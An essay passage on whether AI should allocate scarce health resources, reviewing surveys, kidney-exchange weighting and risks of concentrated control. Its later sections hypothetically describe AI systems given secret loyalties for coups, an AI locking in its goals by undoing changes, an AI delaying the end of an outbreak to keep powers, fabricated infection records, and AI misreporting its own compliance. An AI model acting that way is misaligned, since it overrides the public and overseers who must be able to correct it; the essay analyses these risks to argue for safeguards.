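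Kilov and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by testing whether models notice which facts matter, a skill that moral judgment requires. They gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated conversations. The models often listed a different number of morally relevant features, but the content of their lists stayed much the same. This is good evidence that the distractions did not mislead the models, but it can't show that they noticed the right facts, because a model that always overlooked the same fact would also pass.

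Some philosophers think an AI could eventually give better moral advice than people do. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser, which would apply a person's own principles with more information and fewer biases than the person has. A doctor who believes in treating patients equally might learn from it that she gives less pain relief to women than to men. She could check this in her records, so she would not have to trust the AI's moral judgment.

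Some evidence suggests that people value moral advice from language models. Hosseini and colleagues cite three studies in which people rated it above advice from professional ethicists. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) describes a similar comparison between GPT-4 and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Participants with experience of ethical decisions judged whose advice was more useful for 20 dilemmas from the column. The researchers first showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to reduce the effect of differences in style. However, useful advice can still be wrong, and advising a reader about a family quarrel is much easier than deciding which patients a country will treat.

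An AI with better moral judgment than ours would sometimes disagree with us, and so would score lower on a test that measures agreement with us. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of US doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. An AI that recommended telling patients in 1961 would have scored badly against expert opinion, and its developers might have trained it to agree with the doctors.

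The doctors changed their minds over nearly two decades, as patients and colleagues argued with them and they saw how patients coped with the truth. People could test an AI's moral claims in the same way, by asking for its arguments, looking for the best replies and trying its advice where mistakes are reversible. But a very persuasive AI could convince people of a mistaken view, so their agreement after talking to it would be weaker evidence that the AI is right than the agreement doctors reached by arguing among themselves was for their view.

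## Surveys and public panels on what is fair and who should decide

A government could avoid relying on an AI's moral judgment by asking people which rules they want and telling the AI to follow those rules. It would also have to ask whether people want an AI to apply them, because someone can approve of a rule for allocating ventilators and still want a doctor to apply it.

### Which rules people favour

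In one of the largest experiments, *Lottery or Triage?*, 15,380 people in 14 countries considered a clinic with 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names at random, and half that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors. Agreement was higher for the doctors in every country, but agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. Men, richer people, less educated people and people on the political right agreed with the lottery more than others did.

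The two descriptions differ in both the rule and who decides, so the gap could reflect trust in doctors, a wish to do the most good, or both. The experiment therefore can't show how people would feel if an AI, instead of doctors, chose the nurses who would benefit most.

People also resist lotteries even when they think patients have equal claims. In an earlier experiment, Dutch students considered two patients who needed the only hospital bed. Most said the two were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin.

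People agree more about medical criteria. For *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States. Like the experts who wrote the official guidelines, respondents put health workers and people with existing illnesses first. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that 93% of respondents would give priority for a liver to patients with a better chance of survival, and 77% to patients who are likely to drink less in future. Only 25% would use a prediction of future crime.

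In *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Buckwalter and Peterson (2020) found that Americans supported both doing the most good and helping the worst off when a hospital first hands out scarce equipment. These principles can favour different patients, as in the earlier drug example, so agreeing on them does not settle how to combine them.

Some groups also disagree with each other. Fewer than 15% of the British and American respondents in *Race and resource allocation* would give a ventilator to a patient because the patient belonged to a racial minority, but the share was higher among British respondents from ethnic minorities. Other research cited in *Lottery or Triage?* found that some large groups wanted doctors to rank patients on many criteria, while others wanted no ranking at all. A compromise halfway between these positions might satisfy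 very few people.

### What changes when people discuss it

Most survey respondents have never thought about rationing and answer within minutes. In 2022, researchers gave 47 members of the public in Quebec and Ontario much longer to consider who should get intensive care in an extreme pandemic. Doctors and ethicists briefed them online for a day, and a week later they discussed the criteria in small groups. Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation* that about four in five participants said they had changed their perspective on at least one criterion or value. That figure includes small changes and relies on participants' memory of their earlier views.

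In *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, participants at first tried to avoid the question of who should get care when there is not enough for everyone by calling for more money for hospitals. One suggested leaving the choice to an AI, because any person who made it would be biased. The organisers had to insist that the group discuss what to do in a real shortage.

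Discussion can also leave people less sure. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* describes an earlier series of Canadian town halls, where one woman was surprised by "how completely confused I am now". A survey taken before the meeting might have recorded her as having a firm view.

### Whether people would let an AI decide

Support for medical AI falls sharply when the task is choosing between patients. For *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 198 patients at a German hospital in 2022 and 2023. Of these patients, 87% favoured using AI in diagnosis and 55% in treatment decisions, but only 25% favoured using it to decide the order in which patients are seen and 17% to select patients. Even among patients who supported medical AI in general, 73% did not support its use in triage. However,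 patients only ticked the uses they favoured, so an empty box could mean either uncertainty or opposition.

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023), a British survey, seems to contradict this. It found that 69% of 172 people considered it acceptable for AI to allocate livers. That figure includes people who found it only "slightly acceptable", and the question did not ask them to compare the AI with a human. Most thought an AI would be less biased and more consistent than people, but 73% thought it would be worse at considering the details of individual cases. About 10% said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used, which would be a serious loss if they meant it.

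In the same survey, 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI, so they supported letting it make a limited decision but not giving it full authority. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, reports that British transplant recipients are similarly open to AI but wary of unsupervised use in high-stakes tasks. However, a committee's power to override the AI does not by itself let patients appeal. If only the committee can start a review, a patient whose case looks routine may never get one.

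People have similar doubts about using AI for funding decisions. *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance?* (Shah, 2025) reports a YouGov poll in which 30% of insured Americans trusted AI to evaluate and approve claims. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) reports a survey of 3,915 people in the Netherlands about more automated decision-making in health care. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.8 that it would be risky, 3.5 that it would be helpful and 3.1 that it would be fairer.

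People who were more confident that doctors could tell AI-generated content from human work also tended to expect fairer decisions. Westerbeek and colleagues interpret this as evidence that human oversight matters to the public. The link is weak, since a typical difference in confidence went with only about a 0.17-point difference in expected fairness. Spotting AI-generated content is also a different skill from noticing that an AI has ranked a patient too low.

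A choice experiment published in 2026, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much people care about oversight compared with performance. Respondents chose between medical visits with different features. A clinician's involvement raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18 percentage points, approval by the US drug regulator raised it by 11, and an AI that performed better than a specialist raised it by 32. Many people might therefore accept less supervision of a superintelligence with a convincing record. But respondents were choosing their own care, where a better AI would help them, whereas a more accurate AI that allocates livers could move them down the list.

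People may care more about hearing from a doctor they trust than about following the AI's reasoning. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two citizens' juries with 36 members in total chose between more accurate systems and ones whose decisions could be better explained. For kidney transplants, 92% put accuracy first, although 36% still thought it at least fairly important that a patient get an explanation. Outside health care, most jurors gave explanations more weight. In the German survey, 93% agreed at least partly that they would be open to AI if their doctor first explained how it worked. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) summarises experiments in which acceptance rose when doctors explained and endorsed a system, and patients reacted badly when they weren't told that AI was involved.

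These opinions could change quickly because few people know much about the subject. In *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation*, 218 French patients rated their knowledge of AI at 2.4 out of 10, and only 20 knew of any use of it in transplantation.

### From survey answers to kidney priorities

Before an AI can follow public opinion, someone has to turn that opinion into numbers. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, two patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. Sometimes one patient-donor pair could swap with either of two others, and the algorithm has to leave one of those two out.

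Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not affect priority. They kept the three most popular kinds: age, health-related behaviour and general health. The instructions used age as an example, which probably made more people name it.

Next, 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients, two at a time, in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers then gave each patient a score, p, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible under this formula:

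chance of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Patient | Score | Predicted chance that a respondent prefers this patient to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1 | – |
| 30, rarely drank, past skin cancer | 0.236 | 19% |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 9% |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 7% |
| 30, drank heavily, past skin cancer | 0.036 | 3% |
| 70, rarely drank, past skin cancer | 0.024 | 2% |
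| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 1% |
| 70, drank heavily, past skin cancer | 0.003 | 0.3% |

Finally, they changed the algorithm. It still maximized the number of transplants, but among the plans that achieved that maximum, it picked the one whose patients had the highest total score.

In simulations of five years of matching, the old and new algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The old one treated all eight kinds of patient alike. The new one differed only in how it broke ties, yet it matched the first kind nearly twice as often as the last. Almost all the change affected pairs in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. These pairs have few chances of a swap, so losing a tie hurts them more.

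The scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly. If everyone slightly preferred the first patient to the second, the gap between their scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, partly because nobody had said whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. When they replaced the scores with numbers falling in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the matches hardly changed, so only the order mattered. An AI dividing a whole health budget would often have to choose between helping a few people a lot and many people a little, so it would also need to know how strong the preferences are.

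Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores on real patients, but the United States does use explicit weights to allocate donor lungs. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes a composite score with six components that the transplant network approved for clinical use in March 2023. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* discusses two ways to set such weights. Analysts can work out which weights the existing policy implies, but this carries over any unfairness in that policy. They can also ask doctors, patients and others to compare the criteria directly, in which case the weights depend on whom they ask.

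### Balancing goals written in plain language

Health workers may find it easier to state a goal, such as giving priority to women on low incomes and to older women, than to compare 28 pairs of patients. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) built a system that turns such goals into a reward function for the kind of software that chooses which mothers an Indian charity should phone.

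An earlier system, described in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), let a language model both write possible rewards and choose among them. Verma and colleagues found that the system sometimes favoured one group heavily, or chose a reward that was worse for both groups than another it had written.

Their Social Choice Language Model separates the two jobs. A language model writes 20 candidate rewards as short programs. A scorer then rates each candidate on each goal, usually by simulating which women would get calls and how much they would listen. Finally, a formula combines the ratings and picks the winner. The user chooses whether the formula maximises the sum of the ratings, their product, or the lowest rating. The table uses invented ratings to show how much this choice can matter.

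| Candidate | Low-income women | Older women | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 19.8 | **4.4** |

The three formulas match Atkinson's function with e set to 0, 1 and a very large number, and with goals in place of patients. Under the sum, people gain by repeating themselves. For example, if a user adds a request to help women who can't afford transport, many of the same low-income women will count twice.

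Verma and colleagues tested the system in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They used real data on the women but mostly had to invent how the calls affected them, because the charity had made too few calls to measure their effects well. With the simulation-based scorer, all three formulas beat the earlier system, both on the combined gain for the two groups and on the gain for whichever group did worse.

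The researchers also tested whether the system could avoid side effects. Giving priority to low-income women, for example, can take calls away from educated women without the user realising. When the earlier system's prompt included an instruction to avoid such shifts, the shifts barely shrank and the chosen groups lost their gain. When the new system scored avoiding them as another goal, the shifts fell by about two thirds and the chosen groups kept their gain.

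Even with scoring errors, the winner's combined score is at most 19% below the best candidate's if every rating is between 90% and 111% of its true value. This guarantee covers only the 20 candidates and assumes that the ratings measure what the health worker meant.

### Why majority support may not make a rule fair

Prejudice is the most obvious problem. Respondents in all five countries that Munzert and colleagues studied thought citizens deserved a vaccine more than non-citizens did. An AI that turned their answers into weights would put a non-citizen cleaner behind a citizen who did the same job at the same risk. Freedman and colleagues left out race because most people objected to using it, but this approach protects a minority only from prejudices that the majority rejects. *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, a study of attitudes in 28 countries, argues that majority support for a way of choosing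 patients would not remove the ethical problem.

People sometimes distrust their own preferences. Some of those interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) worried about their own biases, such as favouring patients with children because they were parents themselves, and hoped an AI would be more objective. But an AI trained to copy their choices would also copy those biases.

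Surveys also leave out many of the people whom a rule affects. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* found that in April 2021, 67% of Americans wanted enough vaccine for their own country even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. That survey did not include the people who would have to wait. In the 14-country experiment, the Indian and Ugandan samples came mainly from cities, and all participants were adults. Better sampling could include people in villages, but not patients who have not been born. A superintelligence might try to predict what those patients would want, but nobody could check the prediction in time.

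The wording of a survey question can change the answer. When researchers asked directly, majorities in most of the 28 countries rejected age as a reason to give someone lower priority. Yet most people in the British liver survey would put younger patients first, and age was the most popular criterion in the kidney study. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands* made respondents choose between two patients, which reveals trade-offs but doesn't let respondents say that both deserve equal treatment. Vaccine surveys show the same problem. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* describes a German study in which people preferred an alliance made up only of EU states, and another in which Germans and Americans wanted to send vaccines to the countries with the most deaths. An AI that both wrote the surveys and acted on them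 could steer the results through its choice of questions.

The same person can answer the same question differently at different times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) warns that AI tools built on unstable answers about who should get a kidney may not reflect people's values. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants made the same six kidney choices repeatedly, within and across several sessions, to test whether they changed their minds.

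Such changes matter less if they are random. Suppose 60% of people prefer patient A, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time by accident. The survey will show 58% for A, which understates the preference but still puts A first. If people have instead changed their view of heavy drinkers, an AI using the old weights will keep applying a rule that most now reject. Officials could reduce this risk by making the weights expire every few years unless the public renews them.

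People who believe in democracy can accept all these criticisms and still want the public to choose. Somebody has to set the weights, and ethicists, officials and AI models have biases too. On this view, a majority can have a claim to decide even when it is wrong about who should get a kidney, because people who live under a rule should be able to change it, within limits that protect minorities. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) argue in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* that ethicists can offer guidance, but that legitimate decisions also require knowing what the public thinks is fair.

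That is a good argument for elections and for giving legislators the results of surveys and public panels, but a weaker one for feeding survey results straight into an AI. The 289 people who compared kidney patients received a dollar each, and no patient could vote them out. A superintelligence with full authority might predict public opinion perfectly and follow it for years, but if it then began to ignore that opinion, the public could do nothing about it.

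## What history and political theory show about concentrated control

Political thinkers have long worried about rulers whom nobody could remove. Their arguments apply to an AI manager because the people who would own it, set its goals and maintain its computers could misuse it or lose control of it.

### Whose agent the AI would be

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person (the agent) makes decisions for another (the principal) but has different goals. Wachter (2026) argues in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* that medicine had this problem long before AI, because patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers often want different things.

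Wachter, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, imagines a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no warning signs. Nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan for him. An AI tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits might recommend one anyway, and so might an AI tuned to raise revenue, if insurers pay the hospital for each scan. An insurer's AI would have an incentive to advise against the scan.

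Even an AI that served only the patient would cause problems. Wachter supposes that a new drug delays Alzheimer's disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. An AI tuned to recommend anything that might help the individual would always recommend the drug, at a cost of $25 billion a year for 100,000 patients. He calls the choice between the best treatment and the most cost-effective one a matter of values, and he expects AI to spread one set of values quietly and at scale. In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, Isaac Kohane traces many of these values to the stage of training in which human feedback teaches the model which perspective to put first.

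Greater intelligence would not solve this problem, because a more intelligent agent would serve its owner better. It could make the problem worse, since patients would find it harder to notice that the advice favoured someone else.

### Seizing power with the system

Even a dictator who wants to punish opponents now depends on soldiers and civil servants to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader could make the systems loyal to himself alone. An insider could also give an AI a secret loyalty that testers miss, or a few officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and could succeed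 even in an established democracy.

Their report is mainly about weapons, strategy and hacking. A health service lacks an army's weapons, but the AI that ran one would know where nearly everyone lived and which medicines they needed to survive, and it might have the power to confine people to their homes. Today, a minister who wanted to deny dialysis to opposition politicians would have to persuade many nurses and technicians to go along. An AI with full authority over schedules and supplies could cancel the sessions and record a shortage as the reason.

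Nobody has staged a coup this way, so the evidence is an argument about incentives and the long record of coups by people who controlled armies. That evidence is still a reason to keep staff who can see what the system is doing and can refuse to take part.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it from them. People have this control partly through explicit means such as votes and laws, and partly because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If companies and ministries, each following its own incentives, gave more work to AI, both kinds of control could weaken.

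Public health has an example of the second kind of influence. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army found many volunteers unfit to serve. The alarm over this helped bring in school meals and medical inspections for children. A state that needed neither soldiers nor workers would have one less reason to keep its people healthy.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They no longer work or fight, yet most rich democracies spend heavily on their health, partly because they vote. So the argument depends on whether votes would still matter once an AI ran the institutions that carry out voters' choices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in such accounts, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A scandal, a strike or an election could interrupt that progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*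 (2026) suggests watching whether people still have practical ways to contest or replace the system.

People could also keep their votes but no longer understand why decisions are made. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher used "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithms, and separated two worries about it. One is that institutions collect and use data without people's knowledge, which disclosure laws could address. The other is that nobody can follow the reasoning, however much the institution publishes. Danaher argued that this would undermine the legitimacy of public decisions even if their results were good, because people could no longer participate meaningfully in making them.

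Patients accept many decisions they can't follow, such as an anaesthetist's choice of dose, but another anaesthetist can review that choice and testify if it was careless. If no human could understand a superintelligence's decision, people would have to judge it by its results, which might take decades to appear.

Lock-in is the state in which people can no longer change a system's goals or rulers in practice. Human rulers die, and their successors often change course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman pointed out in *AGI and Lock-In* that an AI could keep the same goals indefinitely, because it could compare itself with stored copies and undo any change. That would be dangerous even if the goals seemed excellent at the time. For example, an AI that had locked in the medical consensus of 1970 might still be treating homosexuality as a mental disorder. The American Psychiatric Association dropped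 that diagnosis in 1973, after gay activists had disrupted its meetings and psychiatrists had argued over the evidence.

### When officials find another use for health data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials in China used a health system against protesters. In 2022 people there needed a green health code on their phones to board a train or enter a shop, and a red code could mean quarantine. That spring, several rural banks in Henan province froze customers' savings. When customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest in June, many of their codes turned red although they had no known link to an infection.

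The city's own investigators found that officials had turned 1,317 customers' codes red, including those of 871 customers who were not in Zhengzhou. Officials could change the codes directly, without persuading a doctor or a judge that anyone was infectious. The scheme came to light because customers compared their phones and complained online, and it angered people far beyond Henan. The city punished five officials. If the software had been able to generate a plausible infected contact for each protester, the customers might never have proved that their codes were false.

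Singapore's government lawfully broke a promise about how it would use health data. Ministers had told the public that data from TraceTogether, the contact-tracing programme, would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021, after nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that existing criminal law let the police obtain the data, and that they had already used it in a murder investigation. The following month Parliament limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. Such promises are hard to keep because many people would think a murder a good reason to look at the data, and there is usually a good reason for the next request too.

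The American case is larger and still in court. Medicaid holds the addresses of tens of millions of people on low incomes. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that officials had assured enrollees, doctors and states that information people gave when applying for health coverage would not be used for immigration enforcement. The Trump administration reversed that policy and began sharing data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. A group of states sued on 1 July 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*.

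In December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed limited sharing from those states. According to CHLPI (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, ICE could receive the address, phone number, date of birth, immigration status and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. It could not receive health records or data on lawful residents. Experts warned that separating the data this way would be difficult or impossible.

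They were soon proved right. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in January the agency running Medicaid sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. ICE passed the data to Palantir, whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. Palantir says the data have been purged. The judge paused the sharing in late May, but officials later admitted that they had sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, then found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version, and an ICE official could not promise that there were no others.

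On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have data on people with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He had not decided whether this also applied to people with temporary protection from deportation, and he told the administration and 22 states to agree on the order's scope (Law360, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*). CHLPI notes that the order does not protect people in other states. In New York, another federal judge refused to block a broader plan to share aid recipients' information with other departments, because the nonprofits suing had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

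An AI manager would need more data than any of these programmes held, all in one place. How that data is stored affects whether police can get it. Germany's main COVID-19 warning app kept contact records on people's own phones, so there was no central list for police to request. Luca, another German app, stored restaurant visits centrally with strong encryption, but police in Mainz still got the details of 21 restaurant guests who might have witnessed a death, after the local health office simulated an infection there to unlock the records.

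### Emergency powers

Governments often take extra powers in an epidemic, and sometimes keep them. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied states of emergency in general, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode in years with a state of emergency than in years without one. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, for example, it would be 7% in an emergency year.

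The correlation can't prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A leader who already plans to jail journalists may declare an emergency to make that easier. Wars, terrorist attacks and economic crises can also lead to both a declared emergency and a loss of freedom. Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, but it had already been weakening the courts and the press for years. Statistical controls can account for some of these differences between countries, but not for a leader's private intentions. The data also end before COVID-19, and an epidemic may be less useful to a would-be autocrat than a war.

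A government can replace a health emergency with one declared for another reason, as Hungary's did. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. That law lapsed in June, but further COVID-19 emergencies followed. In May 2022, as the last of them was about to expire, the government declared a new emergency because of the war in Ukraine.

The usual defence of such powers is that they save lives. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) looked for this benefit in 144 countries during COVID-19 and found no sign that governments that violated democratic standards more had lower death rates. Autocracies may have under-reported their deaths, but that would make violations look more effective than they were, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the finding.

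An AI whose powers grew during outbreaks would have a conflict of interest if it also decided when an outbreak had begun or ended. Even if it did not value power for its own sake, a system rewarded for low infection numbers would do better with the extra powers, so it would have a reason to delay declaring the outbreak over.

### When one system fails everywhere

A mistake can do great damage without anyone seeking power. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system billed her. The government wrongly demanded about A$1.8 billion from some 433,000 people. A clerk who made the same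 mistake would have harmed only the people whose files she handled.

A single failure can also stop everything that depends on a central system. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes bills and approvals between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to get in through a remote login page that required no second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems, which UnitedHealth then disconnected to contain the attack.

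Pharmacists across the country could not check whether insurance would cover a prescription, so some patients paid the full price or went without. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in getting approval for treatment, and 94% reported financial damage. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but the criminals still kept data on about 190 million people.

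Change became central to American health care because hospitals and insurers each found it convenient, not because a government chose it. It only moved information, so surgeons could go on operating while it was down. If an AI had been assigning the surgeons, beds and blood supplies as well, a similar attack would have done much more harm. A superintelligence would probably find and fix an unprotected login page, but attackers might have powerful AI too, and the reward for taking control of the whole system would be enormous.

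### Why COVAX fell short

COVAX, a global scheme set up in 2020 by the WHO and two vaccine organisations, was the closest the world has come to a central manager for vaccines. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect the most vulnerable fifth of people in every participating country, but delivered a little over 900 million.

COVAX's main problem was a lack of doses. Rich countries signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had raised enough money to compete. It then relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, and in spring 2021 the Indian government stopped most exports as infections soared at home. Doses donated by rich countries arrived late, often close to expiry, and some came with conditions on where they could go.

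The formula for dividing the doses was also flawed, because it first gave every country a share in proportion to population, regardless of what the country had bought elsewhere. The Associated Press reported in August 2021 that COVAX had sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than double what it sent to all of Africa in the same month. An AI or a competent official could have corrected the formula quickly if the member countries had agreed, but an AI could not have made India export vaccine or made the United States wait its turn.

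### What the Pandemic Agreement allows

The Pandemic Agreement is partly an attempt to handle the next pandemic better. Its first guiding principle is states' sovereign right to make their own laws (WHO, 2025). The final agreement also includes a clause, quoted from the negotiations by the Irish news site Gript, that denies the WHO any authority to change national laws or to require countries to ban travellers, impose vaccination or order lockdowns.

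The WHO would gain its own supply of medical products under the pathogen-sharing article in WHO (2025). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer that had signed a contract would aim to make 20% of its production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products by risk and need. It would also coordinate a network for buying, storing and delivering supplies.

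This would ease COVAX's shortage but not remove its cause. The parties recognise that emergency limits on trade should be proportionate and temporary, but a government could still stop a shipment at the border. An AI that divided the WHO's doses, however well, would control only about a fifth of the participating companies' output.

None of this is in force, because countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex setting out the sharing system. They missed their first deadline, and the WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time. According to PAHO, the WHO's partner organisation in the Americas, the World Health Assembly later that month extended the talks to its next yearly meeting or an earlier special session. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that countries still disagreed in September about which pathogens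 the system should cover, what laboratories and sequence databases should do, and whom an advisory group should report to. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, countries repeated that they intended to finish by May 2027. Sixty of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

### What central control has achieved

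The best argument for central control is the eradication of smallpox. The disease killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978. In 1967, when it was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year, the WHO began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. Smallpox could return from any country that neglected it, so a country that eliminated it on its own had to keep vaccinating. The WHO set common standards for vaccine, collected weekly reports and sent teams where cases remained. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped, even during the Cold War. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

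Central direction alone did not eradicate smallpox. The WHO's original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of each population. In Nigeria in late 1966, an American doctor, William Foege, had too little vaccine for that, so his team searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The method worked, and the campaign adopted it elsewhere. If the WHO had been able to enforce its plan in every village, it might have taken longer to find this better method. Central teams could also be brutal. The historian Paul Greenough documented vaccinators in India and Bangladesh who broke into homes and held people down.

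Fragmented responses also do serious harm. In spring 2020, American states bid against one another for masks and ventilators, which raised the price without producing more of them. In a modelling study in *Nature Medicine*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimated that sharing COVID-19 vaccines according to need could have prevented up to 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people and governments would have behaved, but even a tenth of that figure would be 130,000 deaths.

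These costs are a reason to give somebody authority over specific shared problems, such as disease reporting and vaccine supply. The campaign that eradicated smallpox didn't need control over cancer care or hospital budgets, and countries could leave it if they wished.

### Dependence on a supplier

A government that hired a company's AI to run its health service would also give the company power. A 2026 American court case concerned this kind of influence. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon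 case*, 2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

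A health minister could share the Pentagon's worry. A developer might change how its model ranks patients in an update, raise the price once hospitals had no alternative, or withdraw the model in a dispute. The developer might also act under pressure from its own government, which would matter a great deal to a country that had bought the model from abroad.

But a developer that can refuse government orders is also a check on the government. Removing the company's influence over its model would leave a ministry in sole control, and the company could do nothing if the ministry told the AI to turn protesters' health codes red. A country could keep a copy of the model on its own computers in case the developer suddenly withdrew it, but courts or another outside body would then need to replace the developer as a check on the government.

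### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Splitting powers has the longest record as a check on concentrated control. In Zhengzhou, officials could act alone because the same authorities handled both the protest and the health codes. In the Medicaid case, a judge who did not answer to the administration stopped some of the data sharing, but only for states that had sued, and only after millions of records had already been handed over. In an AI health system, parliament could set the goals, the AI could allocate resources within them, a separate body could hold the data, and courts could order a halt. The courts would need their own experts and AI tools, because a judge who relied on the AI to report whether it had obeyed would be a weak check. Splitting powers also slows decisions, so more people die in a fast epidemic unless officials have authorised the urgent steps beforehand.

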